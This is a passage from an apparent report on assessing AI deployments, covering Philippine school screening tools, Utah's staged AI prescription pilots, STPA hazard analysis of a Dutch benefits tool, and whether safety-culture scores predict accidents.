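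Public reports suggest how the projects have developed, though matching them to the anonymised cases involves some guesswork. The photographic tool closely resembles SIGLA, which the same centre built to measure pupils' height and estimate their body mass index. In February 2026, Manila Bulletin's *DepEd showcases Filipino-led AI innovation at global education summit* (2026) listed SIGLA in a caption among systems moving "from pilot projects to nationwide implementation". Two months later, the Daily Tribune's *DepEd pilots AI tool to speed up nutrition screening, cut teacher workload* (2026) reported that the department had begun piloting it. If the stage of a project like this were documented, staff could cite it when publicity overstates the project's progress.

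The speech tool may be the app described in Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026), which helps teachers decide in about 15 minutes whether a child may need further assessment. The department plans to introduce the app nationwide in 2027, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026).

A national launch would put far more pressure on referral than a pilot does. Suppose a district screens 2,000 pupils and the app flags 10% of them, or 200 children. If the district's only specialist can assess five children a week, the last child will wait 40 weeks, roughly a school year. A more accurate app might shorten the queue by flagging fewer children who need no help, but the others would still need the specialist.

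### Failures or working safeguards?

Both cases concern delay, and Legara and colleagues report no harm to any child. The cases therefore can't show that a readiness assessment prevents harm. It is also unclear how much of the delay was regrettable.

One way to judge a delay is to look at what changed during it. If the photographic tool went ahead with broader data than it had before, the delay was useful. Dropping the original speech project early was probably cheaper than building a model and then finding that the data did not exist. The reviewers' conditions protected children from being given a label that brought them no help.

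The six months spent getting access to schools are harder to judge. Schools may have used the time to settle consent and privacy, or the forms may just have been waiting for a signature. Legara and colleagues do not break down the time, and they work for the institution they describe. A developer whose product is late has some reason to blame the approvals, and the officials who gave those approvals might describe the same months differently.

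Waiting had a drawback in any case. GMA News reports a 2025 survey in which 25.3% of Filipino children under five were stunted, the first increase since 2015. EdTech Hub's description of SIGLA says that chronic malnutrition in early childhood can leave lasting deficits in memory and attention. It also says that, without SIGLA, teachers measure the children by hand. If they kept doing so during the delay, it mainly took up their time. If they were too busy to measure everyone, some malnourished children went unnoticed for longer.

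### Utah's staged release of AI prescriptions

It is easier to tell a safeguard from a mere delay when someone has written down in advance the conditions for moving on. Utah did this for an AI system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. The company is both provider and deployer, and the one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Under rules the state calls "hard stops", the system can choose only from approved treatments for the skin and must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

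The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's announcement, as reported by Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describe three stages:

| Stage | Who reviews the prescriptions | What the company needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each one before it goes out | At least four weeks, 95% agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events, and state approval |
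| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | At least eight weeks, and the company's safety targets and state approval again |
| Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event | Not applicable |

Accounts of the timing differ. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) both describe a weekly sample in the last stage, and the latter also mentions daily reviews in the middle stage. Under the company's minimum periods, the earliest the system could reach the last stage is 28 December 2026. The state can also move it back, since a severe adverse event returns every prescription to physician review.

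These hurdles are fairly low. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to the company, clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the pilot had apparently met its 95% target before it began. At 95% agreement, 25 of 500 patients would receive a prescription that a physician later disputed, though many disputes might be over which of two reasonable creams to use. Automation bias among the physicians may also inflate the agreement rate.

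The requirement of no serious adverse events can only rule out large risks. If none of 100 patients suffers one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%. Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions makes rare mistakes easier to miss. Suppose 1 in 200 prescriptions is harmful and the company issues 300 a month. A physician who reviews all of them has a 78% chance of seeing at least one harmful prescription that month, compared with 14% for a physician who reviews 30. Patients' complaints would reveal some of the harmful prescriptions that the physician doesn't see.

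The right threshold depends on the task. In a separate Utah pilot for refilling psychiatric medicines, the company Legion needs agreement above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians have less room to disagree about renewing an existing prescription than about choosing a new treatment. The office also tightened the rules for Doctronic, whose AI refills nearly 200 medicines. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines to leave full review. The original rule required only 250 in total, so Doctronic might have handled very few of some types. An unfinished stage is a poor sign of failure. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that a clinician still had to authorise every request, as planned.

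The published requirements for the acne system mostly concern its prescriptions. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has a "Capacity" clause that requires technical expertise, money and an effective plan for monitoring risks, but it doesn't specify a number of physicians or minutes per review.

Assessors using IAR would also look at approvals and law. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board has since formed a working group that reviews proposals. For the acne pilot, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.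 Utah maintains that its pilots do not interfere with federal authority. Under IAR, an unresolved question of this kind might block a rollout or only limit it, and Legara and colleagues leave that judgement to the assessors.

Others object to reducing review in stages. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A draft Utah law from November 2026 takes a similar view. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, under the draft, neither checking a sample nor checking after the output reaches the patient would qualify as "meaningful review". By that definition, the acne system would have no meaningful review after its first stage and could run only under a special agreement like its current one.

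The draft also doesn't count review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. If legislators keep that wording, a hospital could no longer meet the definition just by naming a reviewer. It would also have to record, for every AI tool, which version it runs, which patients it covers, who may act on the output and who is told about a failure. Together, these requirements would be close to a legally binding readiness assessment, although the draft has no bill number yet and the state is still inviting comments.

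### What a predictive test would need

Nobody has shown that IAR predicts which deployments will go well. Legara and colleagues illustrate the five dimensions with the same two cases they derived them from, so the cases were bound to fit. They say independent teams would have to try IAR in other sectors and countries before anyone could recommend it for general use.

In a fair test, assessors would rate many deployments before anyone knew the results, and two teams would rate some of them separately to see whether they agreed. Researchers would then record harms, benefits and stalls as separate outcomes, and decide which stalls were justified without looking at the ratings. They would also need to compare the ratings with a simpler prediction, such as the project manager's own forecast, because an assessment that did no better would add little.

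The number of deployments needed to test a readiness rating depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose 60% of deployments rated "not ready" later stall, compared with 30% of those rated "ready". With equal numbers in each group, a study would need about 84 deployments in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harm is probably much rarer than stalling. If it occurred in 6% of the "not ready" deployments and 2% of the "ready" ones, the study would need about 750.

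Acting on the ratings would spoil the test, because if a project stops, researchers can't see how it would have turned out. They could keep the ratings secret until the end, but they could hardly stay silent about a school that had no lawful basis for recording children. They could keep only the milder gaps secret, but then the most serious warnings would go untested.

The planned launch in Philippine schools partly avoids this problem, since it should go ahead in many places whatever an outside researcher thinks. Independent assessors could rate each region's readiness beforehand and count a year later how many flagged children had seen a specialist. Every region would have the same tool, so the model could not explain differences in the results unless it worked better in some of the country's languages than in others.

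## How can hazards be traced through an organisation before anyone is harmed?

A wrong decision might pass through the benefits office uncorrected even if a readiness assessment has established that the office has reviewers, an appeals desk and a budget for next year. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method of finding out how this could happen before anyone is harmed. Analysts map who directs whom, look for decisions that could lead to a loss, and work out why somebody might make them.

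Nancy Leveson developed System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She considers Charles Perrow too pessimistic about preventing accidents. Aviation engineers were among the method's early users, and SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) covers its use in any industry.

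### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on *System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP), an accident model that Leveson introduced in 2004. Many older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers can break the chain with thicker metal or a barrier. Leveson (2004) argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that chain-of-failure models have limited ability to account for complex human decisions, software errors and organisational causes.

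A system can fail even when none of its parts break, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a more everyday example from the ferries in Washington State. To prevent theft, a rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

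In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits. A *controller* is any person, team or program that takes *control actions* and receives *feedback* on what it controls. Its *process model* is its current picture of the situation. For example, a caseworker who believes an out-of-date income record is correct may refuse a valid claim. Laws, management targets and workplace culture also count as controls, because they limit what people do.

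Leveson and Thomas illustrate the importance of feedback with a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly when it brakes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the missing movement was a better remedy than blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

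### The four steps

Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. In the benefits office, these might be an honest claimant going without income and public money going to a fraudulent claim. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) use STPA to assess a tool for shortlisting job applicants, and they also include loss of fairness or reputation. The choice of losses matters because preventing one can cause another. For example, an office that lists damage to its own reputation as a loss could prevent it by keeping quiet about errors.

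In the same step, analysts describe the *hazards*, system states that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. For example, the office may be withholding payment on a flag that nobody has confirmed. In the worst case, the claimant is honest and has no savings. Reversing the hazard gives a *safety constraint*: the office must not withhold payment on an unconfirmed flag. A second constraint might limit the damage by requiring the office to detect any such case and resume payment within two days.

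The next step is to draw the *control structure*, with authority running down the page and feedback running up. The drawing alone may reveal a manager who sets quotas without seeing how many files go unread, or a helpdesk that hears about errors but can't correct them. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, since people may ignore an instruction and feedback may arrive late or not at all.

Analysts then examine each control action for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas sort these *unsafe control actions* into four groups:

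| What is wrong with the action | Example: freezing a payment |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The office keeps paying a claim after confirming that it is fraudulent |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The office freezes an honest claimant's payment |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The office freezes a payment before anyone has read the file |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The freeze continues after the claimant has proved her entitlement |

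Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because if freezing a payment were always unsafe, the office would give up the power to do it. Analysts keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists. Wrong freezes stay on the list despite the appeals desk, for example, because the desk may be slow or the claimant may never contact it. Each entry also gives a rule for the controller, such as lifting a freeze as soon as the claimant proves her entitlement.

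Finally, analysts write *loss scenarios*. Some explain why a controller would take an unsafe action. For example, a reviewer might leave a freeze in place because the claimant's proof is still in the appeals desk's queue. Others explain why a correct action might have no effect. The reviewer might lift the freeze just after the monthly payment run, leaving the claimant to wait another four weeks.

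### Mapping a Dutch benefits tool

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, carried out an STPA of Avola, a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality use when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules that its makers have turned into software, and legal experts check the result. It is not a learned model. An outside contractor, Bizzomate, developed it, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

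Eight people took part in the study. Three worked on the governance of algorithms for the municipality, and a fourth managed Avola's development and maintenance as its municipal product owner. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the municipality, and two for civil society organisations. After interviews and an introductory workshop, six of the eight attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops. Each participant marked what was missing or unclear on a large printed map that the researchers had drafted. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

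Each group of participants added different items. Municipal staff added the politicians above them, including the aldermen who commission Avola and decide whether to approve it. Civil society staff added routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked which version of the software the municipality had assessed. The ombudsman's staff added the fewest items, mainly counsellors and youth support organisations, but one staff member pointed out that records might be out of date.

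The municipality had already assessed Avola's effects on data protection and on fundamental rights, and EU law will require the second kind of assessment from many public deployers. The researchers obtained the unpublished fundamental rights assessment. Together with the workshops, it exposed gaps in what several controllers would need to know:

| Controller | What it can do | What it needs to know | Gap |
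|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Grant or refuse a claim | The applicant's present circumstances | The records that Avola checks may be out of date |
| Municipality, as Bizzomate's client | Ask for a change to the software | Which errors keep happening | Nobody tracked error rates |
| Aldermen | Approve or reject Avola | What the assessments found | The rights assessment gave no error rate |
| Ombudsman | Investigate and mediate | How anyone tested the rules | The rights assessment mentions legal tests but does not describe them |

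The published extract of the analysis lists three losses: denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. An analyst might add wrongful awards, because an applicant who receives too much may later have to repay the excess.

### Four scenarios, from caseworker to court

De Troya and colleagues wrote four scenarios about how a wrongful refusal could happen and go uncorrected. To make them concrete, suppose an applicant has lost her job but official records still show her old wages.

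**The caseworker.** Avola applies the income rule correctly, but to the wrong income, and recommends refusal. The caseworker should notice the error, but automation bias may be especially strong with software that seems only to apply the law. Disagreeing may also take more effort than agreeing. A civil society participant suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in writing, for quality staff to check. This is plausible, since participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply a correction. If quality staff check only departures, nobody checks cases where a caseworker wrongly agrees with Avola.

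When the applicant complains, the municipality sends the complaint to the relevant department, which gives it to the caseworker responsible for her case. Even if that caseworker corrects the mistake, the municipality may not learn that other records are out of date. Suppose such records cause 50 wrongful refusals a year, one in five of those applicants complains, and 20 caseworkers share the complaints equally. Each caseworker would see one complaint every two years and could reasonably take it for an isolated mistake. Nobody will know to ask Bizzomate for a change unless someone adds up the complaints.

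If the complaint fails, the applicant can turn to the ombudsman, who may want to know how Avola's makers checked the rules against the law. The rights assessment is not detailed enough to show this. The municipality must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations, so the ombudsman could ask for any test results that were kept.

**Public scrutiny.** The ombudsman or a civil society organisation might take the matter to court, where they would need evidence of wrongdoing. They could obtain the rights assessment through a freedom-of-information request, but it would not include an error rate.

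The complaints procedure, the ombudsman and the courts all lack a record of how often Avola's recommendations are wrong and why, and all three safeguards would work better with one. This shared gap is the most useful result of the analysis, and neither testing the software nor listing the safeguards would have revealed it.

The scenarios show how an error could persist, but they are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not count wrongful refusals, and they found no evidence of fundamental rights violations in the assessment.

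They also use STPA's terms more loosely than Leveson and Thomas do. They list automation bias as a hazard, whereas the handbook would treat it as a possible cause of one. A municipality that trained its caseworkers to resist automation bias might then think it had removed the hazard, although an overworked caseworker could still approve the same wrong refusal. Some of their unsafe control actions, such as an ombudsman being "unable to respond" to a complaint, are outcomes rather than actions. A stricter version would name something the ombudsman can change, such as closing a complaint without having seen how the rules were tested.

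### What the public register left out

An *algorithm register* is a public list of the algorithms that a government body uses. This municipality's register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola described the data it uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, but recorded only "Yes" for each of the two impact assessments.

The assessments did find something wrong. Asked on the fundamental rights form which error metrics the municipality used, staff answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If the municipality decided 10,000 claims a year, an error rate of half a per cent would affect 50 people. Staff had no count, so they had no basis for calling the errors marginal or for ruling out a rate like this.

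The assessment, as quoted in the researchers' interview questions, also recorded that instruments for monitoring and accountability were "missing or still under development", and that the municipality lacked proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm. The municipality used Avola anyway. Based on an interview with a staff member, De Troya and colleagues think the thin answers probably reflect a lack of expertise or resources. They also note that Bizzomate may have tested Avola thoroughly without the results being recorded on the form.

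The register is still of some use, since without it outsiders might not have known that Avola existed. De Troya and colleagues also cite research suggesting that keeping a register can push officials to review their systems and identify the risks. But Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. A resident who has lost her benefits probably wants to know how to get them back, while an ombudsman wants test results. Avola's entry would have been much more useful to the ombudsman if it had replaced "Yes" with the assessment's date, the software version and any unanswered questions.

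The four scenarios would apply equally to a learned model, a spreadsheet or a clerk with a rulebook, as long as the records, complaints procedure and documentation stayed the same. An STPA could therefore also cover a scheme such as Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic and caused enormous harm. A learned model would add hazards, such as becoming less accurate as the applicants change.

The analysis also did not test whether Avola's rules match the law, and the researchers did not involve Avola's developers. Artefact-level assessment is the right tool for finding wrongly encoded rules, because running a few hundred past cases with known answers through the software might reveal such an error sooner than workshops would.

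### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Many engineers would instead begin with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). They list a system's parts and the ways each could fail, then trace the effects. Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number*. A broken link to the income records might score 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, which gives 120. The team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

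FMEA and STPA overlap, but each covers events that the other may leave out. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish unreliable behaviour that is harmless from unsafe behaviour in which nothing fails. Applied to Avola, the difference looks like this:

| Event | Would FMEA include it? | Would STPA include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avola is unavailable for ten minutes, and caseworkers wait | Yes | Only if the wait could lead to a loss |
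| The link to the income records breaks, and caseworkers see old data | Yes | Yes |
| The procedure sends a complaint back to the caseworker who refused the claim | Probably not, because nothing has failed | Yes |

Some teams apply FMEA to the steps of a process as well as to equipment. They might then ask what happens if the complaints step fails, but they would still be less likely to consider what happens when it works as designed.

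Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and promote the method, so this claim needs outside support. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), the most substantial evaluation, provides some. It was sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA experts, along with others from NASA and from regulators abroad, learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and most believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

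This is encouraging, but a second team will often find something the first one missed, whatever method it uses. A fairer test would have been to have another group repeat the standard assessment, then compare the two groups' findings. The participants also knew about the 737 MAX crashes when they judged whether STPA would have caught the problems. John Thomas, one of the evaluation's two authors, is also an author of the STPA handbook.

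### Earlier work on AI

Research on STPA for AI has mostly examined whether people can use the method, and less often whether it prevents harm. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people in industry about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. They concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Because the study recorded only first reactions to the methods, it can't show how well they work.

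Delfos and colleagues (2024), in *Integral System Safety for Machine Learning in the Public Sector*, interviewed public-sector professionals and compared the risks they described with those systems theory would predict. The professionals largely left out explicit safety goals, control structures and the tendency of systems to drift towards greater risk. This suggests that STPA would prompt questions they were not already asking, but it does not show that the answers would improve their decisions.

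*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI that covers development and operation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe, argues that the results of such an analysis should shape institutional arrangements as well as software requirements. For Avola, that might mean sending complaints to someone other than the original caseworker.

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to frontier models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) re-examined a scenario for which other researchers had sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It identified several factors that the sketch, which was not meant to be complete, had not made explicit.

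*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints by reversing eight hazards. One requires that the safeguards on a deployed model always be adequate for its actual capabilities. An organisation cannot know whether it meets this constraint without testing the model. In STPA terms, model evaluations are a form of feedback, and a control structure without them would have a serious gap.

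A fairly small group does this research. Dobbe also co-wrote the Avola study and the paper by Delfos and colleagues, and two of the people who wrote *Unsafe at any AUC* worked on the 2023 interviews. Their shared view may well be right, but a trial by people with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence than their agreement.

### Using the same model after an accident

*Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory* (CAST) applies STAMP to an accident that has already happened. Investigators start from the loss and reconstruct the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable then. The aim is to change the conditions that led to the loss rather than to assign blame.

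In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, for example, managers were controllers too. They relied on operators to watch the road but rarely reviewed the video that would have shown whether the operators did. A CAST report would connect that missing feedback with the decision to remove the second operator, without having to classify either as a probable cause or a contributing factor.

Investigators using aviation's HFACS scheme could also record that decision as an organisational influence, but Leveson and Thomas group the scheme with methods based on chains of failures. CAST investigators would then ask what feedback might have shown managers that one operator was not enough.

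*CAST of an Adverse Event Involving Laboratory Data*, a 2024 report from MIT, examined a health care incident involving diagnostic tests. It traced the causes from poor coordination between departments to economic pressure and weak regulation of laboratory testing. The report made dozens of recommendations beyond the changes that followed the original investigation. A longer list is not necessarily better, because a hospital with money for three changes still has to choose among them.

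### Limits of the method

STPA also makes it hard to set priorities, because it gives no probabilities. In the benefits office, "a payment is frozen before anyone reads the file" would be one entry on the list whether it happened once a year or 72 times a day, as it would with two reviewers and 120 flags. Analysts can rank entries by the seriousness of the loss and, if the office keeps the figures, count how often each one happens.

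Some experts regard the lack of probabilities as an advantage. ICAO's *STPA* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, notes that probability estimates for complex organisations are often too unreliable to be useful. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure probabilities can create a false sense of control. Suppose three safeguards each miss one error in ten. If they are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same faulty record, as many as one in ten could get through. The Avola scenarios suggest that a municipality should not assume its safeguards are independent.

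The labour required also limits the use of STPA. An STPA of American laboratory data, also on MIT's list, drew on interviews with 50 people and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and scenarios, which led to 12 main recommendations. The researchers found that many problems arose between organisations rather than within any one of them, so a smaller exercise might have missed them. Few deployers could carry out an analysis on that scale. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a team needs an expert facilitator, typically with years of experience on large projects.

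ICAO suggests that small organisations pool their resources. Dutch municipalities with similar software could share a draft map, but each would have to check it against its own complaints desk. A borrowed map may also be wrong about everyday work, such as the shortcuts a caseworker takes on a busy afternoon. ICAO notes that it is hard to model precisely how front-line staff adapt to changing conditions.

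The results also depend on who draws the map. Two municipal employees, two members of the ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society contributed to Avola's map, but no caseworkers or benefit applicants did. The scenario about pressure on caseworkers therefore came from an outsider's suggestion. Caseworkers might have said that they overrule Avola every day, or described a pressure that nobody else had thought of.

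The ombudsman's staff had a more basic objection. One said that their work concerned "the human interest" and that thinking in systems was completely different. The other pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. In a control structure, the applicant tends to appear near the bottom, as someone others make decisions about. The loss labelled "denial of benefits eligibility" covers unpaid rent and the shame of having to borrow from relatives, but doesn't mention either.

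De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps cannot convey the human story. Interviews with applicants could supply some of it, and might change the analysis. For example, an applicant who gave up after one unanswered letter could show that the complaints route fails before any complaint reaches a caseworker. But studying applicants one at a time might never reveal that 50 people had the same problem, so an ombudsman would benefit from both maps and interviews.

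Finally, an organisation may treat a finished analysis as proof of safety. Kroll and colleagues say audits and documentation may be "rituals" when nobody has checked whether they reduce risk, and STPA could become one too. STPA produces a list of constraints, but somebody still has to enforce them and revise the map when the software or staffing changes. The municipality could add "STPA: Yes" to Avola's register entry without changing how it handles complaints. A more useful entry would name the person responsible for each constraint and give the latest evidence that it holds.

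## Can an organisation's safety practices be measured, and do the measurements predict failure?

A municipality could name a person responsible for every constraint on Avola, but it would still depend on caseworkers to report bad records. Researchers have tried for decades to measure such habits in factories, oil platforms and hospitals. *Safety culture* is the set of shared norms and habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. *Safety climate* is narrower. It is employees' shared view of how much priority their organisation gives to safety, which researchers can ask about in a survey. If the scores predicted accidents, a regulator could use them to find dangerous workplaces before anyone was hurt.

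### How other industries measure safety culture

The idea of safety climate comes from the psychologist Dov Zohar. According to *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals*, his survey covered eight subjects, including managers' attitudes to safety, the pace of work, the status of the safety officer, and the effect of safe conduct on promotion. Later researchers reduced the list to as few as two. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined 29 questionnaires with between three and 69 questions, so two companies' climate scores may measure largely different things.

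Organisations also use interviews, reports of *near misses* (errors that could have caused harm but didn't) and audits. In the benefits office, the four methods might look like this:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | "My manager would rather I read a file properly than met my target." (Agree or disagree) | Staff may give the answer their manager wants |
| Interview | "Tell me about the last time you overruled the score." | Interviews take time, and the results depend on the interviewer |
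| Near-miss reports | Wrong freezes that staff caught before payday | A low number may mean that nobody reports them |
| Audit | Does every reviewer have a training certificate? | Records may not match what people do |

Near-miss reports can mislead. Suppose a careful office has 50 near misses a year and its staff report 80% of them, while a careless office has 200 and its staff report 10%. The careful office records 40 and the careless one records 20, so the more dangerous office looks twice as safe. Injury records have the same problem. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit that suggested up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus.

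Many assessors combine methods. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?* (Perry, 2016) describes how the risk-management company DNV GL examined its own culture with a survey, accident data, interviews and a review of its management system. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that interviews at Norway's rail administration gave different results from the questionnaire, and argues that a questionnaire alone is not enough.

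### How well scores predict accidents

The main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies of workers ranging from miners to hairdressers. A correlation can run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that better scores went with fewer accidents or injuries:

| What the researchers compared | Number of samples | Correlation | Source |
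|---|---|---|---|
| A group's climate score and its accidents and injuries | 13 | −0.39 | Christian and colleagues |
| One person's view of the climate and that person's accidents and injuries | 27 | −0.14 | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's climate score and its later injuries | 11 | −0.24 | Beus and colleagues |
| A group's past injuries and its later climate score | 10 | −0.29 | Beus and colleagues |

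These correlations are real but modest. If the scores and injury rates of 100 teams both followed a bell curve, which is a crude assumption for injuries, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that about 29 of the 50 worst-scoring teams were also among the 50 with the most injuries, compared with 25 by chance. With a correlation of −0.39, it would be about 31. A regulator could reasonably use such a score to choose which teams to visit first, but not to conclude that a team is safe.

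The figure of −0.39 also shouldn't be read as a forecast, because most of the studies behind it measured climate and accidents at about the same time, and many researchers compare this year's score with last year's accidents. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that their employer neglects safety, in which case the accident lowered the score.

Beus and colleagues tested separately whether past injuries predict safety climate scores and whether the scores predict later injuries. Past injuries were the slightly better predictor, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite order, with a correlation of −0.33 between scores and later accidents and −0.22 between past accidents and scores, although it mixed data on individuals with data on groups.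 Together, the results suggest that accidents and scores each predict the other weakly, and nobody has established which prediction is better.

The relationship also seems to vary between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between a group's score and its later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a good score may be unrelated to injuries or even go with more of them. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the only element of climate that consistently predicted fewer injuries (−0.30). Groups that rated their safety procedures more highly later had slightly more injuries (0.19). That result came from four small samples and could easily be chance, but it doesn't support judging a workplace by its safety procedures.

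Many safety questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, which can inflate the measured link between an employer's safety practices and accidents. Roofers will say that their job is very dangerous and will also have more falls, whatever their employer does. An AI survey that asked caseworkers how often the software makes mistakes would have the same fault, because it would partly measure the model rather than the organisation's safety practices.

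A score also goes out of date. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) linked 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites of one chemical company to more than 14,000 incidents over four years. The survey predicted the more severe incidents for only three months. If the researchers had counted those incidents over a full year, as many studies do, they would have concluded that climate did not predict them. The cut-off might differ at another company, and 42 sites is a small number for studying rare events. Still, an organisation that runs its survey once a year may spend most of that year relying on a result that no longer predicts severe incidents.

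### Hospital studies

Hospitals are a closer comparison for the benefits office, because the people most at risk are the patients, not the staff who fill in the survey. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a 2021 review, found only one study that related nurses' safety culture to deaths. In that study, a positive culture was associated with 8% lower odds of dying. At a death rate of 2%, that is about 16 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. The difference would matter a great deal if culture caused it, but hospitals with a good culture may also have more nurses or healthier patients.

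The same review found that nursing units with a better culture had more satisfied patients, with a correlation of 0.27. However, satisfaction may be a poor measure of safety, because patients notice delays and rudeness but may not notice that a nurse nearly gave them the wrong drug.

Newer studies report similar findings but are not conclusive. *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth* (2026) compared six Brazilian maternity hospitals and found that those with higher culture scores generally had fewer bad outcomes. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers tested only for a relationship in the direction they expected, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. *Enhancing hospital safety* (2025) reports a strong link between climate and safety performance, but safety performance refers to behaviour such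 as following procedures and volunteering for safety work, not to accident rates. The study also could not establish cause and effect. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, note that earlier studies disagreed about how culture scores relate to the rate of harm.

### Good scores shortly before an accident

In 2013, a Dutch air force helicopter hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing, weeks after its squadron had completed a culture survey. Each of the survey's 28 questions offered five descriptions of working life, one for each rung of a "ladder" from an immature culture to a mature one. In one description from the middle rung, breaking a rule was unacceptable even if people doubted that the rule made sense.

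A "ladder"-based safety culture assessment rated a squadron very mature in how it handled rule-breaking and how it balanced safety against the mission, but accident investigators named both as causes of the squadron's accident. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) therefore titled their paper *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*.

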